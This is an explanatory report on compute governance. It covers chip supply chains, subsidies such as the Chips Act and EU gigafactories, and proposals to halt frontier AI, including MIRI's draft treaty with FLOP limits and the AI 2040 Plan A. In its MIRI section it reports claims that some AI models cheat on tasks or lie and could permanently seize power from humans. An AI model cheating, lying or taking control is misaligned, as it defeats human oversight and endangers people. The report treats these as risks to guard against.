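# Compute as a lever over the pace of AI progress: subsidy, restriction and pause

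## Compute and the points at which its supply can be changed

Artificial intelligence systems need large amounts of computing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips made by a handful of firms. Governments already influence where those firms build factories, which customers they may sell to, and how quickly a data centre gets permits and electricity. A government could therefore try to speed up AI progress by paying for more compute, or to slow or stop it by limiting compute. Some people want public money to raise the supply. Others want to halt the training of more capable models and enforce the halt by controlling chips. Still others want limits that officials can tighten or loosen as the evidence changes.

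The idea that governments can use compute to steer AI owes most to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Several of its nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. In a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues tell readers that suspicion of these ties is healthy.

### What compute is and how people count it

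The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. They usually compare hardware with the H100, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia. The research institute Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their on-paper speed.

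Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, experimental compute into testing research ideas before and around that run, and inference compute into running the trained model, for customers or inside the company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, a law that capped only final runs would leave most research spending unrestricted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that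 OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference.

### How compute combines with data and algorithms

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data, which a model learns from, and algorithms, which determine the operations the chips perform on that data. Skilled people supply and combine all three. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which reduces the model's error on its training task (predicting the next word, for a language model) in a fairly regular way. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In its simplest form, error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and a is a small positive number, so each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws do not reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which can improve suddenly.

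Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer can do as much with its existing chips as it could previously have done with twice as many, so capability can rise without new hardware. Newer models also don't always take more training compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Algorithmic progress still depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new methods.

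Over the thirteen years to 2023, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than a hundredfold over the same period. Sastry and colleagues attribute the faster growth in compute to higher spending, as developers bought more chips and built larger clusters. This matters for policy because governments can intervene in the purchase and production of chips.

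### From the lithography machine to the power supply

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML relies on a few suppliers for optics and light sources, according to the market-research firm Yole Group in Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*

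The chipmaking machines go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan does roughly 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count.

Before a processor from the foundry can be used as an AI chip, it needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. The three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Supply has been tightest for memory and packaging. In 2025 the four designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging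 but only about 12% of its advanced processors, since phones and personal computers use those too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. Memory then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to go in them.

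Every AI chip needs every component, so a government that wants more chips has to add capacity at whichever stage is scarcest at the time, while one that wants fewer can restrict any stage. Cutting supply is also faster than raising it, because a new factory takes years, while a cut in processor output would affect chip shipments in about 16 weeks and data centres perhaps three months after that.

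The finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from such companies. Electricity is the last point at which supply can be changed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 figure that the world's AI chips use over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

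Governments have a possible measure in each direction at every stage. They already use some of these; others are only proposals or possibilities.

| Stage | To raise supply | To lower supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Fund research; guarantee orders for machines | Refuse export licences for machines |
| Foundry | Subsidise factories or cut their taxes | Set a legal limit on yearly chip output |
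| Memory and packaging | Subsidise new lines; commit to purchases | Restrict output or sales |
| Data centre | Speed up permits; pay for public computing centres | Refuse permits; limit the size of sites |
| Power | Fund generation; give priority on the grid | Withhold or delay connections |

The largest interventions in the supply of compute so far have been subsidies and export controls. The United States and the European Union each committed about $50 billion to semiconductor manufacturing under their Chips Acts. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted sales of the equipment for making them.

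### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few firms supply it.

Large AI clusters are easier to detect because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and large data centres cover the area of several football fields. However, satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing, and a determined state could build underground. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that nobody can acquire the tens of thousands of chips needed for an advanced training run inconspicuously. Trade records since then make that claim look too strong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only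 $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* treats as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, that sum would buy over 100,000 H100s. The gap showed up in public statistics only after the goods had moved.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object. Whoever holds it can disconnect other users, and capacity that one user takes up is unavailable to others. Once someone publishes an algorithm, by contrast, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

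Measuring compute means counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, which is far easier than measuring a research team's talent. The worldwide total is still an estimate, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* relies on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press for its figures.

The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, because a regulator has only a few sellers to deal with and newcomers cannot easily replace them. The 2024 paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips above 90%. The lower figure of 60% is Nvidia's share when the total also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

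Compute controls become less effective over time at limiting any fixed level of capability, because better algorithms and hardware let a smaller cluster achieve what once took a conspicuous one. Heim and colleagues argue that only a few developers will probably have the most capable models for as long as larger scale keeps improving results. They concede that controlling compute is a poor way to control specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

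Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is "a powerful lever for influencing the pace of the field" because of its importance to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. They think public support for chipmaking has probably already sped up AI progress. To slow it down, they outline a production quota, a legal limit on the number of AI chips made in a year, and a compute reserve, a public body that would buy chips and release them at a chosen rate. They recommend neither. They note that societies rarely give officials power over the speed of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether doing so for AI would be wise.

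### Stock and flow

Most of these measures change the flow of new chips but not the installed stock. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute installed and makes 100 more each year. After a year it has 200. If a government halves output, it has 150 instead, so the stock still grows, but by 50% rather than 100%.

A cut in chip production would quickly affect the total stock of AI compute, because recent chips make up most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. It estimates that the stock tripled that year, which means about 13 million were new. If output had been half as large, the stock would have doubled instead, to roughly 13 million. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times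 a year since 2024.

Even if chip production stopped entirely, developers could still train new models on the millions of chips that already exist. To limit the use of those chips, a government needs a rule such as a compute cap (a legal limit on the compute in one training run or in one developer's research) or a pause (a halt to training more capable models).

Frontier developers also have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute from other users. The five with the most compute probably used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the total, keep growing a third faster than the whole, and hold about 80% within five years. A moderate cut in chip output might therefore raise prices and leave other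 users with less compute before it slowed frontier developers much. Once those developers could no longer increase their share, chip production would directly limit their growth.

### Overall pace and who gets the chips

Many compute policies change who has chips without changing how many there are. Public computing programmes such as the American National AI Research Resource give academics access they could not otherwise afford. Export controls can work the same way. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New American controls then closed that market, but the factories kept producing memory and sold it elsewhere. By the second half of 2025 the four American designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply.

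From here on, the subject is how a change in the total compute available to the field speeds up or slows down AI progress. The division of chips between countries and companies is relevant only where it alters that pace, as it would if a frontier developer outbid everyone else for a shrinking supply.

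## The case for speeding AI up with public support for compute

Officials who want public money for compute expect it to bring faster economic growth, more of the research that companies neglect, a lead over rival countries, and wider access for universities and small firms. Some of these aims require more total compute, while others only require dividing the existing chips differently.

### Growth and innovation

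The growth argument has three premises: more compute brings more capable AI sooner, more capable AI raises what an economy can produce, and private firms without public support will build less compute than would be worth having, or build it later. If all three are true, public money that brings compute forward also brings higher incomes forward.

Most of the published work concerns the second premise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP. It attributes growth in rich countries mainly to total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by only 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues expect 20 to 45% in the United States if AI affects every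 sector. Robin Hanson modelled machines able to do all human work and got growth of 45% a year. If AI eventually raises yearly output by 7%, the middle estimate, reaching that level a year sooner is worth about 7% of one year's output.

The Council thinks recent data seem to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence because, as the Council concedes in a footnote, the figure measures the investment itself, before any productivity gains. The Council also notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology investments of the 1970s and 1980s. A lag that long is a reason to start early, but it means extra compute might not raise growth for years. None of these estimates separates the effect of public support from what companies would have built anyway, so the third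 premise needs its own evidence.

### Research and users that the market neglects

Companies buy compute mainly for products they can sell. AI research in public health, climate or basic science also benefits people who never pay for it, so companies have too little reason to fund it. Sastry and colleagues describe subsidised compute as one way to correct this market failure. According to the news site MeriTalk, Darío Gil, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, believes AI could within a decade double the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year. He also said that the federal government and universities don't have enough AI compute. The doubling is a target, and nobody has yet shown that more compute would achieve it.

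The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that most academics and many startups cannot afford large-scale compute, because buying it often requires a long contract with one of the biggest cloud providers. It proposes a financial market in which buyers could get compute for a short period or fix a price for future use. It also calls for technology companies to give researchers access to more of their computers, data and models through the National AI Research Resource. Giving researchers more computing power has support from both parties. An earlier House report, which the Democrat Ted Lieu helped release, also recommended it (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026).

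If more people can run experiments, the field may find better algorithms sooner. But wider access speeds up AI overall only if the newcomers make better use of the chips than frontier developers would, or if their demand leads manufacturers to produce more. Sastry and colleagues add that subsidised compute achieves little without people skilled enough to use it.

### Security and leadership

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the public summary of the same 2025 plan, opens by stating that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. NDTV quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The argument is that the most capable AI will give its owner a large military and economic advantage, and that a country keeps its lead by adding compute faster than its rivals. On this reasoning, the leading country must keep building because its rivals will not stop.

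The economist Daniel Lacalle defends this view in a November 2026 opinion piece on Freedom Bunker. He argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. By his figures, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. By that measure, the United States was extending its lead, which is a better argument against stopping construction than for paying companies to build more. Whether rivals would overtake a leader that slowed down is disputed.

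EU officials want computing centres on European soil for security reasons, so that companies and governments rely less on foreign providers. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips inside would still be American.

### The instruments and how long they take

Among forms of public support, research funding usually takes the longest to produce more compute. Public money can help engineers develop better chips or chipmaking machines, but this can take decades, as it did for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Research on algorithms can produce results sooner because it needs no new chips.

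Grants and tax credits make chip factories cheaper to build. A grant pays part of the cost, while a tax credit lowers the company's tax bill in proportion to what it invests. Either can lead a company to build a factory it would otherwise have delayed or abandoned. Sastry and colleagues say that adding fabrication capacity takes years and many billions of dollars. As long as memory remains scarce, a subsidised processor factory would add few finished AI chips.

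In an advance purchase, a government agrees to buy computing time from a data centre before it is built, so the developer can show lenders a guaranteed customer. The EU is using this method for its AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres that companies will build and run. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) calls public buyers the "anchor customer" and says the centres are expected to open within 18 months of selection. When chips are scarce, though, such a purchase may only divert them from another buyer. It raises world supply if chipmakers expand production, which takes years.

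Governments can also build public computing centres or rent capacity from cloud companies for researchers. Renting gives researchers compute almost at once but creates no new chips. Building is slower, and according to the Freedom Bunker piece, a 100-megawatt facility takes less than 12 months to build in China, about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

Faster permits cost the public little and help projects that companies already want to build. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centres, one of the orders that accompanied the AI Action Plan (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). If permits account for half the difference between American and Chinese building times, removing that delay would open a 100-megawatt site about six months earlier. Getting power can take longer. By Lacalle's figures, American power plants and storage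 projects typically take about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting commercial operation. A government can help sooner by moving a finished data centre up the connection queue, but only if the grid has power to spare.

### Programmes in force in late 2026

The United States spreads its support across many programmes. Its Chips Act provides roughly $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, and its main public computing effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The executive order, as quoted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers with secure cloud systems for training models and running simulations. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second, using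 about 230 megawatts. Low-precision speeds vary greatly with the number format, so power is a safer basis for comparison. Measured by power, the department has about an eighth of the capacity that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists four more machines on the way, named Discovery, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The last two are in partnership with Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) also announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, access to models and cash. These commitments are the reverse of a subsidy, because the partners are supporting the government's programme.

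The European programme is larger on paper but has moved slowly. The European Commission dates it to February 2025, and an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals for 60 sites. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together, opened the formal competition in July 2026. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, it will support up to seven projects:

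| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Processors required by the second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |

Public funding, including national contributions, could reach €10 billion, and the Commission hopes it will attract at least €20 billion of private investment. According to Stan, the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far, which equals the maximum for all seven first phases. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

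If all seven sites reach full size, they will hold at least 600,000 processors. Even if each processor matches three H100s, their combined compute would be about a seventh of what the world added in 2025.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks before that deadline, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had bid, though that proves little so early. Financing was a clearer problem. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to 3 December for the larger sites, and to 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones so that governments could finish their budget procedures. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable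 and said she hoped projects would start within a year. The Commission had once aimed to pick winners by the end of 2025. If it signs contracts in 2027 and builders take the full 18 months, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028 or later, over three years after the announcement.

Europe already has public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world and that another large system, Alice Recoque, will arrive in 2027. Individual countries are adding smaller sums. France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from the gigafactory on its territory. DSIT's *Apply to become an AI Factory Antenna* (2025) describes a British scheme for sharing European AI computing facilities, under which the government offers up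 to £2.5 million over three years and EuroHPC would match the funding up to €5 million.

Figures for China are harder to verify. Lacalle writes that the new five-year plan targets 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, a category much broader than AI chips. He also cites a Chinese ministry's report that computing capacity for AI rose 146% in a year. He expects total data-centre capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to over 60 by 2030. He considers access to advanced chips China's main constraint, so money and electricity alone may add less AI compute than these totals suggest.

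### Public money beside private money

Sastry and colleagues think public support can speed AI up, but they conceded in early 2024 that governments might find this increasingly difficult as private investment grows. Private spending has roughly tripled since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, and its figures imply that the same firms spent about $250 billion in 2024.

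At the 2026 rate, the four firms spend about $2 billion a day. The table compares that with the main public programmes, converted at $1.20 to the euro and seven yuan to the dollar.

| Programme | Sum | Time the four firms take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| American Chips Act, semiconductor manufacturing | About $50 billion over several years | 25 days |
| EU gigafactories, all public money | Up to €10 billion over several years | 6 days |
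| France's advance order | €100 million | Under 2 hours |
| China's target for information infrastructure | 3.8 trillion yuan over five years | 9 months |

The comparison is rough because the Chinese target may include private investment and the American firms don't spend only on AI. However, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that most of the firms' third-quarter investment went to chips and server sites. A subsidy can also attract more private money than it costs. The EU hopes to attract two private euros for each public one, but it would need far more than that to make a large difference to the world total.

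Public money could matter more if private investors pulled back. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall about $163 billion short. Covering that shortfall for one year would take more than thirteen times the public money in the whole gigafactory programme.

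Governments are more likely to speed AI up where something other than money is holding companies back. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. More money for data centres would not have fixed that delay. A grid connection, a new memory production line or a permit that lets a supplier finish sooner could add more compute than a larger sum spent competing for the same chips.

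## The case for stopping frontier development by restricting compute

People who want to stop frontier development agree with supporters of subsidies that more compute brings more capable AI sooner, but object that this AI would arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want governments to withhold the compute developers would need to build it.

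### The argument for a halt

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin with how developers make AI systems. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than written by engineers. Nobody can say with certainty why the resulting model made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend is known as the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve it before they build superintelligence, because they haven't yet solved much easier problems. Users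 can still trick current models into giving answers that developers try to prevent, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie.

With most technologies, people learn from accidents and try again. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even disastrous misuse of AI as a tool. But they don't expect a second chance after building a system that can permanently take power from humans, which they think would plausibly lead to extinction.

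Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The case for the agreement would hold even if the probability were much lower. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments already guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Nobody can check such numbers against past cases. The survey does show that the worry is common among specialists, but a reader who puts the risk near zero has little reason to accept a halt on these grounds.

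People also disagree about how long a halt would need to last. Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, even if a shorter one turns out to be enough.

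Proponents of a halt would rather limit what models can do, but they propose limiting compute because inspectors can count chips and operations in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once one does, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Telling harmful uses of a model from harmless ones is much harder than spotting a large training run.

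### The six-month pause of 2023

An earlier proposal asked for much less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, quotes the letter in its findings and puts the number of prominent signatories at over 1,000, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

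The labs did not pause. Many of their leaders say they would slow down only if others did too. The same bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying so in 2026. Under a voluntary pause, each company has a reason to wait for its competitors to stop first, so later proposals rely on governments.

Later proposals also replaced the fixed term with conditions. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. In the later version of their paper, Scher and colleagues say their agreement describes how such a ban could work.

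### An international agreement with limits in FLOP

The first version, from November 2025, includes fifteen articles of draft treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. Training runs would fall under these rules:

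| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The technical body could permit larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medicine.

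The ban would set its limit below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these models have published weights that can't be withdrawn, so people could keep using them, but the ban would prevent them from training the models much further.

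Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, but methods have improved since. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations in November 2025 would achieve about what 2 × 10^25 achieved in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The new limit is therefore close to the one in the 2023 letter, but it would last much longer.

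The threefold trend is also why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Even if governments enforced the limits perfectly, after a little over four years of improvement at that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, would match what a banned run of 10^24 can do today. Some discoveries bring faster gains. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. The agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

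### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep owning and using their chips. Cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow, because 16 H100s running at half their rated speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

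Large declared sites would be a more urgent problem, because 100,000 H100s running at the same speed could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. Inspectors would therefore monitor these sites continuously, using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also require slower connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow connections could serve existing models but not train new ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

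New chips would be supervised from the factory onwards. Coalition members could buy them, but other countries normally could not. The Executive Council could also set a production quota that allows enough chips to replace old ones and some growth for approved uses. The quota would stop a country from stockpiling enough chips to leave the agreement and build superintelligence before others could react.

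Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Officials would interview researchers, track where former AI developers work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They concede that a completely different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Surprise inspections would also need the consent of every Council member, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, and rivals in general face the question of whether that is reassuring enough.

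If a country kept pursuing superintelligence, members could begin with sanctions and move on to sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes on AI hardware. These measures would apply to countries that never joined. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

### A staged start and the admitted costs

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement now, so they sketch a six-stage plan. It starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and early work on tracking chips. In the second stage, the countries tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and preparing society,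 and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

This gradual start conflicts with their warning about delay. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better methods could undermine it. If the first three stages took three years and the threefold annual trend continued, a run of 10^24 operations would by then match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today. Governments could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues published the shorter conference version in July 2026, eight months after the first version, and kept the 10^24 limit. On the same trend, that limit had already become about twice as permissive in practice.

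They also name several costs:

- People would go without benefits that more capable AI could bring.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could reveal commercial or military secrets.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.
- Governments could abuse powers to monitor computing and researchers.

They answer the last objection by arguing that superintelligence itself could put unprecedented power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison supports a halt only if superintelligence is close. If it is far off, the new surveillance powers would be in place long before the danger they are meant to prevent.

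### Plan A: stop, agree on rules, then resume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that earlier wrote the scenario AI 2027, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group describes *Plan A* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the plan, each country first declares its compute. All new training then stops, while companies continue to run existing models and inspectors check that the chips perform only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called total research transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give access to their models, so governments can see what others are doing and agree to ban methods they consider dangerous. The models' weights stay private, because anyone could remove a published model's safeguards and a secret project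 could use the model for its own research. The plan also includes a way to destroy compute if the deal collapses.

Plan A relies less on restricting compute than the MIRI agreement does. After the halt, countries build more data centres, and most progress comes from using more compute. The plan mainly slows progress in algorithms, because companies that must publish each new method have less reason to pay for the research. Progress is then easier to see, since a new data centre is more visible than a new idea, but far more compute exists if the deal fails.

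Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer Plan A to Plan S, a halt of several decades. They point out that treaties eventually collapse, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years, and that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. They would rather use a period of cooperation to study more capable systems under supervision. They think Plan S would be better if the deal is stable and more capable systems would add little to safety research. The AI Futures Project has since said that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

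Kokotajlo and his co-authors judge that a well-implemented Plan A would probably prevent both a loss of human control and an extreme concentration of power. They think a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Both judgements assume that governments have adopted the plan and carried it out well. They are less sure about adoption. They consider the plan plausible enough to aim for, but they expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, and their scenario assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world. They worry most about a harmful AI design getting past every safeguard, which could happen even if both countries kept their promises.

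In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that limits on large data centres would achieve little if researchers published a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research. The reply was that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe, though stricter rules might be worth having if there were enough political support. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, instead favoured letting research on algorithms continue while heavily restricting the supply of compute. The contributor guessed that restricting compute alone might often gain 15 to 30 years, but gave no calculation. The guess depends on how much algorithmic progress slows when researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

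### Two bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed narrower measures that need no agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very high power per rack of servers. Based on the power figures for H100 clusters, 20 megawatts would supply fewer than 16,000 H100s, so the size test is up to a thousand times looser than MIRI's threshold of 16.

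The bill would leave existing data centres running, so at first it would limit frontier developers' growth without stopping their work. It would also bar American suppliers from sending chips or servers abroad for large-scale AI unless the receiving country had comparable laws. Without that provision, companies could build their next data centres in another country.

The moratorium has no fixed term. According to the text published by the U.S. Senate, it would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following and expressly ended it:

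- required federal approval of AI products before release, to make sure they were safe and effective;
- prevented job losses from AI and shared its profits with the public;
- ensured that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of affected communities.

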